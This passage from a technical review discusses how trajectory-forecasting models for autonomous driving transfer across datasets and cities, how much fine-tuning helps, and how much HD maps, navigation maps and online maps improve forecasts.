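Training on all three datasets together lowers MTR's score on nuScenes from 2.86 to 2.27 (lower is better), which put it first on the public nuScenes leaderboard at the time. The gain is largest in turns. The score falls from 4.85 to 2.82 for left turns and from 2.58 to 2.31 for straight driving, but rises slightly for stationary cars, from 2.15 to 2.23. This fits the idea that nuScenes contains too few turns to learn from.

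Training on all three datasets together helps little on the large ones. The score on Waymo doesn't change, since the other two datasets add only 12% more examples. AutoBot's score on Argoverse 2 doesn't improve either, and *UniTraj* suggests that the model is too small to use the extra data.

*UniTraj* tested its pooled models on the same three datasets they were trained on, so the results do not show whether a pooled model can handle a new dataset. Training on two datasets and testing on the third would have measured that. In the equal-size test, the pooled models apparently had three times as many training examples as the others, so their lead of 3% to 4% over the home models may come from the amount of data as much as from its variety.

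AutoBot scored 14.35 on nuScenes after training on 30,000 scenes from a traffic simulator, much worse than the 3.55 it scored after training on nuScenes alone (lower is better). Training on the simulated scenes first and then on nuScenes did not help, giving 3.56.

### Changing the city within one dataset

To compare cities without changing how the data was recorded, *UniTraj* used nuPlan, a planning dataset with recordings from several cities. It trained a separate AutoBot model on 10,000 examples from each of three cities and tested each model in all three. The scores are again brier-minFDE.

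| Trained in | Pittsburgh | Boston | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | **2.4** | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | **2.2** | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | **2.1** |

Across the six transfers, models trained in another city score on average 64% worse than models trained in the test city. In the equal-size test between datasets, which used the same forecaster and format, transferred models score on average 56% worse. Changing the city alone worsened scores about as much as changing the dataset, so differences in recording are unlikely to explain most of the gap between datasets once the data have a common format. The comparison is rough because each nuPlan model learned from a single city and a third as many examples, and such narrow training widens the gap.

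The test controls for the sensors, the map format and the number of examples. It doesn't separate the effects of roads from those of drivers, since Boston and Pittsburgh differ in both. It also doesn't establish whether the 10,000 examples from each city are equally varied.

*UniTraj* attributes the Singapore model's poor average to left-hand traffic. That can't be the main reason for all the losses, because the Boston model does worse in Pittsburgh (4.1), where people also drive on the right, than in Singapore (3.4). Its score is 71% higher (worse) than the local model's in Pittsburgh and 62% higher in Singapore. Mirroring the Singapore scenes before the test would show how much the side of the road matters.

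Chance may also explain some of the differences. *STEP* trained four forecasters nine times each on different parts of Argoverse 2, and AutoBot's results varied especially widely. Each pair of cities has only one figure, so a difference such as 3.4 against 3.5 means little.

### Pittsburgh and Miami

In *STraj*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test within Argoverse 1, using LaneGCN and the newer HPNet. The models received 2 seconds of motion and predicted the next 3. The table gives the minFDE in metres for the best of six predicted paths.

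| Model | Tested in Pittsburgh, trained there | Tested in Pittsburgh, trained in Miami | Tested in Miami, trained there | Tested in Miami, trained in Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 1.49 | 2.67 | 1.42 | 4.82 |
| HPNet | 1.22 | 2.28 | 1.35 | 3.89 |

In Pittsburgh, models trained on data from Miami have 79% to 87% higher error than models trained on local data. In Miami, models trained on data from Pittsburgh have about three times the error of the local models. Both cities are American and the data were recorded the same way, so this is strong evidence that a change of city can by itself increase error substantially.

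HPNet's large average error in Miami comes from the 36% of cases in which its forecast is off by more than 2 m. Since the other 64% are off by at most 2 m, the missed cases must be off by more than 7 m on average. Errors that large suggest a wrong turn or a badly wrong speed rather than a general loss of precision.

Zhang and colleagues note that scenes from Miami contain more road users and lane segments, and that these counts are more evenly distributed across scenes. A model trained there therefore learns from a wider range of scenes. They do not mention matching the cities' training sets in size, so the amount of data may also contribute. In nuPlan, by contrast, the Pittsburgh model transferred better than the other two. How well a model trained on Pittsburgh data transfers therefore depends on which scenes the dataset contains and where the model is used next.

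### Predicting transfer from the data

Testing how well forecasters transfer between every pair of datasets takes a lot of work, so Westny and colleagues looked for a way to predict this from the recordings alone. They used 24 datasets, with recordings ranging from traffic on German motorways to pedestrians in Zurich and Cyprus.

They began by training one embedding network on all 24 datasets together. It turns the past track of each road user, along with its neighbours and any available map, into 32 numbers. During training, one decoder has to reconstruct the input X from these numbers Z, and another has to predict the future Y:

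$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{Rec}(Z) - X \rVert^2 + \lVert \text{Pred}(Z) - Y \rVert^2$$

The numbers the encoder produces must retain both what the scene looked like and the information needed for the forecast. After training, Westny and colleagues discarded the decoders and kept the encoder.

They then summarised each dataset as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution in 32 dimensions, with mean μ and covariance Σ. They calculated μ by averaging the embeddings within each scene and then averaging the results over all scenes. Σ describes the spread around μ, and is the sum of the variation between scene averages and the average variation among road users within a scene.

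The last step compares two Gaussians using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an evaluation dataset e and a training dataset t, it is

$$D(e \,\Vert\, t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_t^{-1}\Sigma_e) + (\mu_t - \mu_e)^{\top}\Sigma_t^{-1}(\mu_t - \mu_e) - 32 + \ln\frac{\det \Sigma_t}{\det \Sigma_e}\right]$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and large if many evaluation scenes lie where training scenes are rare. It also depends on which dataset is used for training and which for evaluation. Suppose two one-dimensional datasets have the same mean but standard deviations of 3 and 1. Training on the wide dataset and evaluating on the narrow one gives a divergence of 0.65. Swapping them gives 2.90, because much of the wide dataset then lies outside the range of the training data.

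To check the method, Westny and colleagues trained a reduced version of QCNet on each of 24 datasets and tested it on the other 23 without further training, giving 552 pairs of training and test datasets. The rank correlation between the divergence and the minADE over 3 seconds was 0.81, where 1 would mean that the two measures rank the pairs identically. The ratio of mean speeds alone predicted the error less well.

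The divergence also helps in choosing a training dataset. The table compares four rules for picking one source for each target. The last column shows how much higher the error is, on average, than with the best possible choice.

| Rule | Picks one of the three best sources | Extra error |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest KL divergence | 83% of targets | 21% |
| Closest mean speed | 38% | 70% |
| Largest dataset | 21% | 243% |
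| Random choice | 13% | 667% |

Choosing the largest dataset is a poor rule here, which again shows that quantity cannot replace relevance.

A correlation of 0.81 is easier to reach over such different datasets than among city driving datasets alone, because any sensible measure would separate motorways from pedestrian squares. The 552 pairs are also far from independent, since five of the 24 datasets are parts of the same small pedestrian collection. Westny and colleagues correlate the divergence with the error itself, not with the gap, so a target dataset that is hard for every model raises the error whatever the source dataset.

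The divergence also does not show why two datasets are far apart. The embedding network processes roads, behaviour, tracking noise and map format together, so a difference in any of them can increase the distance. A company could use the divergence to decide which data to train on, but not to determine whether its problem is the new city's junctions or its own sensors.

### Why transfer is lopsided

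In *UniTraj*'s full-size test, where lower scores are better, MTR trained on Waymo scores 3.10 on nuScenes, only 8% above the model trained on nuScenes. MTR trained on nuScenes scores 7.38 on Waymo, about three and a half times the 2.13 of the model trained on Waymo. Westny and colleagues note that Gilles and colleagues found the same asymmetry with nuScenes.

The embeddings suggest an explanation that matches the wide and narrow distributions above. In a two-dimensional plot, nuScenes fills a small region inside the broader areas covered by Waymo, Lyft and both versions of Argoverse. Waymo includes counterparts to most of what happens in nuScenes, along with much that never occurs there. The divergence is 358 when Waymo is the training dataset and 36,602 when nuScenes is.

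The direction of that difference is more reliable than its size. When Westny and colleagues left Waymo and two other datasets out of the embedding network's training, the two values were 134 and 968. Changing a covariance setting can also shrink the typical divergence by a factor of 875 while hardly affecting the correlation with transfer error.

Part of the asymmetry comes from the difference in dataset size. When AutoBot is trained on the full datasets, its loss is 11% when transferring from Waymo to nuScenes and 179% the other way. With 30,000 training examples from each dataset, the losses are 31% and 114%. The gap is smaller but still large, so the range of scenes must matter as well.

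To interpret a transfer result, readers therefore need to know which dataset the model was trained on and which it was tested on. A model trained on a broad dataset can look robust because the test dataset is narrow. MTR's 8% loss on nuScenes would be a poor guide to its performance in a city with junctions that Waymo's vehicles never recorded.

### Further training in the new place

The direct remedy is fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on data from the new location. *STEP* fine-tuned four forecasters, already trained on Argoverse 2, on the German roundabout dataset rounD. It tested them on situations where a car entering the roundabout can wait or go first. Fine-tuning took a twentieth as many training rounds as training on rounD alone. The table gives the minFDE in metres for six predicted paths.

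| Model | Argoverse 2 only | Argoverse 2, then fine-tuned on rounD | rounD only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 6.34 | 3.59 | 3.62 |
| FJMP | 15.07 | 6.99 | 5.78 |
| AutoBot | 12.46 | 3.18 | 3.99 |
| Wayformer | 8.07 | 2.68 | 2.98 |

Without fine-tuning, the errors are about two to three times those of the models trained on rounD. Brief fine-tuning removes most of the difference, and for three of the four models the final error is lower than that of the model trained only on rounD.

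The models trained on Argoverse 2 were much better at predicting who would go first than at predicting positions. *STEP* measures this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher chance of entering first to a random case in which the car did so than to a random case in which it waited. The AUC was 0.97 to 0.98 before fine-tuning, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for the models trained on rounD. The decision apparently depends on gaps and speeds that are similar in both places, while the exact path depends on the roundabout. This suggests that road shape and local speeds caused much more of the position error than any difference in how drivers give way.

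The test scenes are a random subset of rounD, so the fine-tuned models had already trained on other scenes from the same roundabouts. Their low errors show only that a model can quickly learn a few particular places.

In *COTTA*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) transferred QCNet from Argoverse 2 to recordings from Daejeon and Sejong, South Korea. The model predicted 4 seconds of motion from the previous 2, with errors measured in metres.

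| Training | minADE | minFDE |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 only | 0.767 | 1.460 |
| Korean data only | 0.540 | 2.720 |
| Argoverse 2, then all layers on Korean data | 0.205 | 0.721 |
| Argoverse 2, then only the decoder on Korean data | 0.182 | 0.444 |

The best result came from freezing the encoder, which processes the map and tracks, and retraining only the decoder, which produces the paths. A new decoder could hardly have compensated for an encoder that failed on Korean roads, so the model's ability to encode a scene seems to have transferred better than its ability to predict paths from it.

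Park and colleagues emphasise that this cut the final error by 84% compared with training on Korean data alone. That baseline is weak, because its final error is five times its average error and higher than that of the untuned model, which had never trained on Korean data. Compared with the untuned model, the reduction is still large, at 70%. Part of it may come from adapting to shorter inputs rather than to Korean roads, because the untuned model had learned from 5 seconds of past motion and now received only 2. The recordings also come from two vehicles on fixed routes, so the training data probably included many of the test roads.

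### Adapting without a local training set

Zhang and colleagues study adaptation to a new city when the data contain past tracks but no futures. Their method, STraj, trains the model on its own predictions in place of the missing futures. It keeps a prediction only if it points in nearly the same direction as one from an earlier training round and the model is relatively confident in it. For LaneGCN in Miami, this lowers the minFDE from 4.82 m to 2.79 m, closing 60% of the gap to the local model. In Pittsburgh, where the gap was smaller, the minFDE falls only from 2.67 m to 2.59 m.

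Once the predicted seconds have passed, a vehicle has usually recorded what the other road users did, and this can be compared with the forecast. *T4P* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) uses these recordings for test-time training, in which the model continues learning as the vehicle drives.

Earlier methods mostly adjusted only the last layer, because training on a few delayed examples can easily damage the rest of the network. T4P updates the deeper layers too and, to keep them stable, trains the model to reconstruct hidden parts of the tracks and lanes. It also keeps a small set of learned numbers for each road user, which adapt to how that road user moves while in view.

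T4P reduced the average final error from 2.07 m to 0.92 m for 3-second forecasts across three pairs of datasets, and from 2.05 m to 1.59 m for 6-second forecasts across three other pairs. The gain was largest when moving from INTERACTION to Lyft (2.95 m to 0.82 m) and small from Waymo to Lyft (1.35 m to 1.17 m), so models trained on narrow data seem to gain the most. Longer forecasts also take longer to check against what happened, but the two sets of pairs differ, so the results don't show how much this delay matters.

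This approach does not help during the first seconds at an unfamiliar junction, when the vehicle has not yet observed how road users move there. It also changes the model while the vehicle is in use, after its developers have finished testing it.

### What fine-tuning makes a model forget

Training on new data can overwrite what a model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *UniTraj* measured this with AutoBot and 30,000 examples from each dataset. Fine-tuning a Waymo model on Argoverse 2 improved its brier-minFDE on Argoverse 2 by 0.92 but worsened it on Waymo by 0.52. Fine-tuning an Argoverse 2 model on Waymo improved its brier-minFDE on Waymo by 2.06 but worsened it on Argoverse 2 by 0.98.

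Westny and colleagues found that forgetting tends to be worse when the two datasets differ more. Across 20 pairs, the rank correlation between KL divergence and the increase in error on the old dataset was 0.73, with a wide 95% confidence interval from 0.40 to 0.91. The transfers that most need fine-tuning therefore probably also cause the most forgetting.

Training on old and new data together largely avoids the problem. If *UniTraj*'s Waymo model started from its scores in the equal-size test, it ended at about 3.12 on Argoverse 2 and 3.74 on Waymo. The AutoBot model trained on the pooled datasets did better on both, scoring 2.80 and 3.13, though its training data also included nuScenes. With this approach, a company must keep all its old recordings and train on them again for each new city.

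Forgetting is harmless if each city has its own model, but it matters if a single model has to serve every city or a car drives from one city to another. *STEP* and *COTTA* tested their fine-tuned models only on the new data, so their results don't show how much accuracy the models lost on American roads. With the frozen encoder, fine-tuning changes only the decoder, so a vehicle could avoid any loss by storing both the original and fine-tuned decoders and using the one that matches its location.

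## How much a map helps, and how detailed it must be

Fine-tuning requires recordings from the new city, but a vehicle can carry a map before its first drive there. Navigation maps cover almost every road and often cost nothing, while HD maps are expensive to make and cover few places. If both kinds of map are correct, the choice between them depends on how much the HD map's extra detail improves the forecast.

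### What each level of map adds

A car's past track may show that the driver has begun to turn or brake, but it contains almost no information about the road ahead. An HD map describes that road lane by lane. A navigation map, or standard-definition (SD) map, describes whole roads and often merges several lanes into one line.

| Question | HD map | Navigation map | No map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the road bend? | Exact curve of each lane | Approximate course of the road | Only where other vehicles' tracks reveal it |
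| Which exits exist? | All, lane by lane | All, road by road | Only those that other vehicles take |
| Which lanes may turn? | Yes | Only if someone has added this detail | No |
| Who must yield? | Often, from signs, signals and priority rules | Sometimes, from marked stop signs and traffic lights | No |

Suppose a car approaches a crossroads in a lane that only allows left turns. With an HD map, a forecaster has one likely exit to consider, while with a navigation map it has three. A forecaster that gives each of the three exits a probability of 1/3 has a brier-minFDE penalty of (1 − 1/3)², or about 0.44, even if one of its paths is exactly right. A forecaster that gives the left turn a probability of 0.95 has a penalty below 0.01.

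Even a perfect map does not determine what a driver will do. Abdel Madjid and colleagues point out that people turn from the wrong lane, cross solid lines and ignore stop signs. A forecaster should therefore treat a forbidden turn as unlikely rather than impossible.

Other road users can partly replace a map. *Action Sequence Predictions of Vehicles in Urban Environments* (2020) removed one input at a time from a model that predicts manoeuvres, and removing the map made the largest difference. Adding the surrounding traffic helped much more when the model had no map, so the two inputs must provide some of the same information. For example, a car turning right ahead shows that there is an exit, but a forecaster without a map doesn't get this information on an empty road.

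### Navigation maps on Argoverse 1

Schmidt, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Navigation Maps for Learning-Based Motion Prediction*, replaced the HD map in two forecasters, LaneGCN and HiVT, with roads from OpenStreetMap (OSM), a free map maintained largely by volunteers. They kept only roads open to cars, placed a point every 2 m along them and left out other details, such as the number of lanes. The forecasters used 2 seconds of motion to predict the next 3.

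They also tested knowledge distillation, in which a trained "teacher" model guides the training of a "student". It suits a company that has HD maps of the few areas where it records data but wants to drive elsewhere. The teacher receives the HD map and the student, which has the same design, receives the navigation map. For each road user, both models produce an embedding, a list of numbers that combines its motion with the nearby map. The student learns to predict the true path and also to match the teacher's embedding:

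$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forecast}} + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} (\xi^{\text{teacher}}_i - \xi^{\text{student}}_i)^2$$

Here d is the length of the teacher's embedding ξ. In one version, the student's embedding is 50% longer, which leaves room for other useful information. After training, the student no longer needs the teacher or the HD map.

The table gives the minFDE in metres for the most likely path and for the best of six.

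| Map and training | LaneGCN, one path | LaneGCN, six paths | HiVT, one path | HiVT, six paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 3.44 | 1.28 | 3.27 | 1.24 |
| Navigation map | 3.17 | 1.21 | 3.14 | 1.15 |
| Navigation map, longer embedding | 3.16 | 1.21 | 3.09 | 1.11 |
| Navigation map, distillation | 3.12 | 1.20 | 3.16 | 1.15 |
| Navigation map, distillation, longer embedding | 3.07 | 1.17 | 3.08 | 1.09 |
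| HD map | 2.96 | 1.08 | 2.98 | 1.03 |

A useful summary is the share of the HD map's benefit that the navigation map recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{E_{\text{no map}} - E_{\text{navigation}}}{E_{\text{no map}} - E_{\text{HD}}}$$

For six paths and the original embedding length, the share is 35% for LaneGCN and 43% for HiVT. With distillation and a longer embedding, it rises to 55% and 71%. These higher figures somewhat favor the navigation map, because Schmidt and colleagues did not use the longer embedding in the models with an HD map or no map.

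Most of HiVT's improvement also comes from the longer embedding rather than distillation. With the longer embedding held fixed, distillation lowers the error by only 0.02 m for HiVT and 0.04 m for LaneGCN.

The average gain is small, about 0.1 m, partly because most cars continue along their road, where a forecaster hardly needs a map. Schmidt and colleagues found that LaneGCN with a navigation map made fewer errors above 2 m than the version without one, which suggests it misjudged fewer turns. In one example, the version without a map missed a turn that both versions with a map predicted. In another, only the version with the HD map predicted a turn into a side road at a sharp angle.

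Distillation could also have a drawback in a new city. A navigation map does not show individual lanes, so to match the teacher, the student has to infer them from the road's shape and the traffic. The lanes it infers may follow patterns typical only of Miami and Pittsburgh. Schmidt and colleagues tested the student in those two cities, so their results do not show whether distillation would still help elsewhere.

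### OpenStreetMap on Argoverse 2

A 3-second forecast often ends before the car reaches the next junction. In *OSM vs HD Maps*, Liao, Doshi and colleagues (2023) therefore repeated the comparison on Argoverse 2, where forecasts cover 6 seconds. They used a larger version of HiVT and maps with a radius of 100 m or 125 m around the car. They also marked OSM points within 10 m of a stop sign or traffic light as part of an intersection.

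| Map | Radius (m) | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.66 | 4.12 | 0.47 |
| OSM | 100 | 1.38 | 3.23 | 0.43 |
| OSM | 125 | 1.04 | 2.24 | 0.32 |
| HD | 100 | 0.94 | 1.93 | 0.29 |
| HD | 125 | 0.93 | 1.88 | 0.28 |

Measured by final error, OSM provides about 40% of the HD map's benefit with the smaller radius and 84% with the larger one. Liao and colleagues attribute this to OSM having less detail near the car, so the model gains more from seeing additional roads. That is unlikely to explain OSM's improvement of a whole metre. A car must average 60 km/h to travel 100 m in 6 seconds, so few city cars reach the added map area during the forecast. The larger radius also improved the HD result by only 0.06 m.

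Liao and colleagues credit the improvement to both the larger radius and the intersection markers, but do not report a result for each change alone. They also report only one result per condition, so random variation in training may have contributed. A single figure such as 84% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much of the HD map's benefit a free map can provide.

With the larger radius, the errors with OSM and the HD map are almost the same for the first 3 seconds and then diverge. Lane detail seems to matter mainly once a car has had time to reach a junction and choose an exit.

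Liao and colleagues also looked through more than 1,000 scenes and found little difference between the two maps on straight and curved roads. At one intersection, the HD version predicted a turn that the OSM version missed because the intersection had no marker. They chose these scenes by hand, so the examples don't show how often the problem occurs.

HD maps improved forecasts for cars, buses and motorcycles but made little difference for pedestrians and cyclists. Liao and colleagues attribute this to pedestrians not following lanes. So a developer who wants better pedestrian forecasts has little reason to pay for lane-level maps.

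The model ran slower with the coarse OSM map than with the HD map (about 5.4 Hz compared with 7 Hz) and used more memory (6.3 GB compared with 4.4 GB).

### Newer forecasters without HD maps

*Intra-Agent Motion and Inter-Agent Relation Learning for Map-Free Trajectory Prediction* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reached a minFDE of 1.13 m on Argoverse 1 using only tracks. The model estimates an end point for every road user and uses the end points' relative positions to infer who will follow, cross or merge with whom. Lane connections would normally provide some of that information.

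Among the models in their comparison, the best earlier result was 1.25 m without a map and 0.99 m with one. The new model therefore narrows the gap between the best models with and without a map from 0.26 m to 0.14 m. It is slightly better than Schmidt and colleagues' best LaneGCN with a navigation map (1.17 m), but worse than their best HiVT with one (1.09 m).

This comparison does not show that maps have lost half their value, because its best model with a map dates from 2022 and Xiong and colleagues did not test their own model with a map. The ideas that improved the forecast without a map might improve a forecast with one just as much.

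The older figures without maps are also uncertain. *Efficient Baselines for Motion Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists an error of 1.39 m for the forecaster WIMP without a map in one table, and 1.61 m or 1.14 m in another, depending on the training objective. If 1.14 m is right, WIMP, a 2020 model, had already come within 0.01 m of the 2025 result. Changing the training objective would then change the error more than adding a map did for LaneGCN or HiVT.

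Another approach uses an HD map only during training. *Map-Free Trajectory Prediction with Map Distillation and Hierarchical Encoding* (2024) trains a student model without a map to imitate a teacher model that has one. This improved the student's accuracy and kept more of its predicted paths on the drivable area. Like Schmidt and colleagues' students, it may have learned where roads usually lie in the training cities.

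Some recent "map-free" forecasters still receive information about the road. *BEVTraj* (2025) replaces the stored map with features computed from the vehicle's current sensor data, which can include road borders and drivable areas. If such a model performs well, the vehicle can do without a stored map but may still need information about the road's shape.

Navigation data can also help with longer forecasts when the driver's route is known. *SD-RouteFusion* (Voloshyn, Martens and colleagues, 2026) predicted the path of the recording vehicle itself from a camera image, its recent motion and a route along OSM roads. It used 480,000 recordings from ten European countries and the United States. Adding the route reduced the final error of 8-second forecasts from 5.58 m to 4.51 m, and from 6.43 m to 4.63 m in turns. For 5-second forecasts, the final error fell only from 2.10 m to 1.96 m, and the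 average error rose from 0.93 m to 0.99 m.

These gains are larger than a map alone could provide for other vehicles. Voloshyn and colleagues derived each route from the start and end of the vehicle's real path, so the model was given the exit the driver took. A self-driving car knows its own route but not those of the cars around it. A simple formula that followed the correct route at constant speed still had a final error of 12.02 m, so knowing the route leaves much to predict.

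Forecasting without HD maps has thus improved most clearly for 3-second forecasts on Argoverse 1, where the map matters least. For forecasts of 6 seconds or more, lane detail still helps in Liao and colleagues' results.

### Does a map help in a new place?

All these comparisons use cities from the training data, so they don't test whether the benefit carries over to an unfamiliar city. There is a plausible argument either way.

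The argument that a map aids transfer runs as follows:

1. The road largely determines a vehicle's path, through its bends and exits.
2. A correct map shows the bends and exits of a new place as accurately as those of a familiar one.
3. The relation between roads and paths is much the same everywhere, since drivers mostly keep to their lanes.
4. A forecaster trained with maps learns this general relation.
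5. It can therefore apply the relation to the new map, while a forecaster without a map has to guess the road's shape.

The opposing argument starts from the same map but treats it as one more unfamiliar input:

1. In a new place, the map contains shapes and connections that were rare or absent in training.
2. The maps of a few training sites are distinctive enough for a forecaster to recognise each site.
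3. Training rewards any pattern that reduces the error, including the usual path through one particular junction.
4. Such patterns are useless or misleading elsewhere.
5. A forecaster with a map can therefore lose more accuracy in a new place than one that never depended on a map.

How much a map helps on unfamiliar roads depends mainly on whether the forecaster learns from it that vehicles follow lanes or that vehicles at a particular junction usually turn left. A model can learn both, and the balance probably varies with its design and the number of different roads in its training data.

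Some designs make the general relation between the map and a vehicle's motion easier to learn. *Map-Adaptive Goal-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2020) introduced GoalNet, which takes its candidate paths from the lanes of the current map. When the researchers trained it in one city and tested it in another with more unusual roads, GoalNet lost less accuracy than two other forecasters, MTP and MultiPath. In one example, GoalNet's forecast followed a curve in the road, while the other two extended the car's past motion.

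Ye, Zhou and Wang found a similar difference in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenet-Based Domain Normalization* (2023). The simple baseline NN + MAP lost much more accuracy on unfamiliar roads than LaneGCN did. They attribute LaneGCN's smaller loss to its detailed use of the relative positions of lane centre lines. Both models use a map, so having one is evidently not enough to prevent a large loss of accuracy.

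Teaching a forecaster directly which paths are drivable also seems to help. *Informed Spectral Normalized Gaussian Processes for Trajectory Prediction* (2024) gave a forecaster this knowledge before training, then trained and tested it in different places within the nuScenes and Argoverse 2 datasets. Accuracy still fell substantially in new places, but the informed model generally did better than the versions without this knowledge, most clearly after training in Boston or Palo Alto. It also did better in the training cities, so the knowledge may have improved forecasting in general rather than transfer to new places specifically.

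There is strong evidence that driving models memorise places. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) tested planners that work directly from sensor data, running two versions of each on the same 7,941 scenes. One version had trained on other drives through most of these places, and the other had trained elsewhere in the same cities.

The planner DiffusionDrive scored 87.5 points when it had trained at most of the test places and 81.4 when it had not, on a scale that rewards progress and penalises collisions and leaving the road. At places where a training drive had passed within 5 m in the same direction, the difference was 6.9 points. At the remaining places it was 0.7 points, which could be chance.

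But a model can memorise paths without a map. DrivoR, a camera-only planner trained without maps, lost 3.4 points in unfamiliar places. Removing the map from a forecaster might therefore take away useful road information without removing all the memorised paths.

### The test that would decide

To settle the question, researchers would need to test the same forecaster with and without a map, on familiar and unfamiliar roads. Let E be its error in each of these four cells. The value of the map on one kind of road r, and the change in that value between familiar and new roads, are

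$$V(r) = E_{\text{no map}}(r) - E_{\text{map}}(r), \qquad D = V(\text{new}) - V(\text{familiar})$$

The map reduces the loss from moving to a new place if D is positive and increases it if D is negative. Forecasts on new roads are worse with the map than without it only if V(new) is negative.

Suppose the error with a map rises from 1.0 m on familiar roads to 1.6 m on new ones, and the error without a map rises from 2.0 m to 2.4 m. D is −0.2 m because the error grows less without a map. But on new roads, the forecaster with a map is still more accurate by 0.8 m. A study that reported only the percentage increases in error, 60% with a map and 20% without, would make the map look harmful.

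Argoverse 2 covers six cities, which is enough for the experiment. For each map condition, researchers would train one model on all the cities and six more that each leave out one city, using equal amounts of training data and the same test recordings. Two map conditions would require 14 models, or 42 if each is trained three times to measure the effect of chance. Adding a navigation map as a third condition would raise the 42 to 63.

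Measuring how much a map helps requires training a separate version of the model without one. *Map-Free Trajectory Prediction with Map Distillation and Hierarchical Encoding* reports that its teacher model, trained with a map, became much less accurate when tested without one. This result shows how much the trained model depends on the map, but not how accurate it could have been if trained without one.

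### Which cells have results

The table gives final errors, in metres, from the closest tests of forecasters. Errors in different rows are not comparable because the datasets and forecast lengths differ.

| Forecaster and test | Map, familiar | Map, new | No map, familiar | No map, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN in Miami, trained there or in Pittsburgh | 1.42 | 4.82 | – | – |
| SCOUT at one German intersection | – | – | 0.83 | 1.07 |
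| HiVT on Argoverse 1 (new streets, known cities) | – | 1.03 | – | 1.24 |
| HiVT on Argoverse 2 (mostly known streets) | 1.88 | – | 4.12 | – |
| ReCoG on INTERACTION (novelty of the hidden test unclear) | 0.65 | 1.26 | 0.72 | 1.17 |

In the two HiVT rows, the HD map reduces the error by 54% on mostly known streets and by only 17% on new ones. This difference may not mean that maps help more on known streets, because the forecasts there cover 6 seconds instead of 3, and a longer forecast makes the map more valuable on any street.

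ReCoG is the only forecaster in the table with all four numbers, which give a D of −0.16 m. But its hidden test probably resembled the training sites, so this result is weak evidence about unfamiliar roads.

Results from the Naive model that Navarro and colleagues tested on unfamiliar layouts cannot fill a table cell either, because the missing map is not the only difference between that model and their others.

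Poh and colleagues report results for all four cells for two planners, but the planner learns to draw the map during training instead of receiving it as input. The table shows how many points each planner lost in unfamiliar places, with and without this map task.

| Planner | Loss with the map task | Loss without the map task |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Latent TransFuser | 3.5 | 5.8 |

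The map task made no difference to DiffusionDrive's loss. It raised the score of the Latent TransFuser version trained at most of the test places by 2.0 points, and therefore that of the version trained elsewhere by about 4.4 points. The argument for transfer would lead us to expect this larger gain. The evidence is weak because the comparison uses a single training run of each version, and when Poh and colleagues repeated the training with the map task, Latent TransFuser's loss ranged from 2.8 to 4.9 points.

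No study has tested a current forecaster that normally takes a map as input in a new city without the map. Researchers have tested forecasters such as LaneGCN and QCNet in new cities with the map, and have removed the map only in tests on the training cities. Wang and colleagues note that most research on motion prediction focuses on improving accuracy within one dataset, which may explain the gap.

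The corresponding cell for navigation maps is also empty, although a company entering a new city is most likely to have a free road map and no HD map. *Forecast-MAE* (2023) provides a suitable split of Argoverse 2, with Miami, Pittsburgh and Austin for training and Dearborn, Palo Alto and Washington, D.C. for testing. Liao and colleagues have shown how to add OSM roads to the same dataset, so researchers could fill both cells without recording new data.

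## When the map is wrong, out of date or drawn by the car itself

HD maps and navigation maps improve forecasts when they match the road, but they don't always match it. The mapmakers may have made a mistake, the vehicle may misjudge its position on the map, or a road crew may have repainted the lanes. A vehicle can instead use its sensors to draw an online map while driving. Such a map is always current but less accurate than a good prepared map, especially in places missing from the mapping software's training data.

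### Four faults at one junction

Suppose a car is driving north towards a crossroads on a road with two northbound lanes, each 3.5 m wide. The left lane is only for left turns and the right lane only for going straight on. The car is in the middle of the left lane, and its driver is about to turn left. Each of these faults can make a forecaster predict that the car will go straight on:

| Fault | What the map shows | Effect on the forecast |
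|---|---|---|
| Misplaced geometry | Every lane 2 m too far west | The car appears to be in the right lane |
| Missing element | No road to the west | There is no exit on the left to choose |
| Wrong link | The left lane leading into the road north | Following the lane means going straight on |
| Changed road | Old markings that let the left lane go straight on | The forecast follows a rule that no longer applies |

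The car is 1.75 m from the line between the lanes, so a shift of 2 m is enough to put it on the wrong side. If the car misjudges its heading by 2 degrees, it misplaces a lane 50 m ahead by 1.7 m. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) warn in *VectorMapNet* that locating a vehicle on a prepared map can introduce metre-scale errors.

Missing map elements do the most harm to forecasters that choose their predicted end points from the mapped lanes, as DenseTNT does. A wrong link between lanes is harder to find than a missing element, because every line can still be in the right place. An outdated map may have been correct when it was made, so the only way to find its errors is to compare it with the present road.

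### How a car draws a map

VectorMapNet is an early online mapper that works in three stages. The first converts camera images, lidar measurements or both into a grid of features seen from above. The second finds map elements in this grid, such as road borders, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings, and gives each one a type and a rough bounding box. The third draws each element as a chain of points. It predicts one coordinate at a time, each based on the previous ones, until it produces a signal that the chain is complete.

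Distance is a problem for cameras because an image doesn't record depth directly. If the ground is flat and the camera is at height h, a point on the road at distance d appears at an angle α below the horizon, with tan α = h/d. A small error δ in that angle, for example because the car pitches as it brakes, changes the estimated distance by about

$$\Delta d \approx \frac{d^2}{h}\,\delta$$

For a camera 1.5 m above the road, an angular error of 0.1 degrees changes the estimated distance to a point on the road by 0.12 m at 10 m and by 1.05 m at 30 m. Lidar measures distance directly but provides less information about painted markings. VectorMapNet was more accurate with cameras alone than with lidar alone, and most accurate with both.

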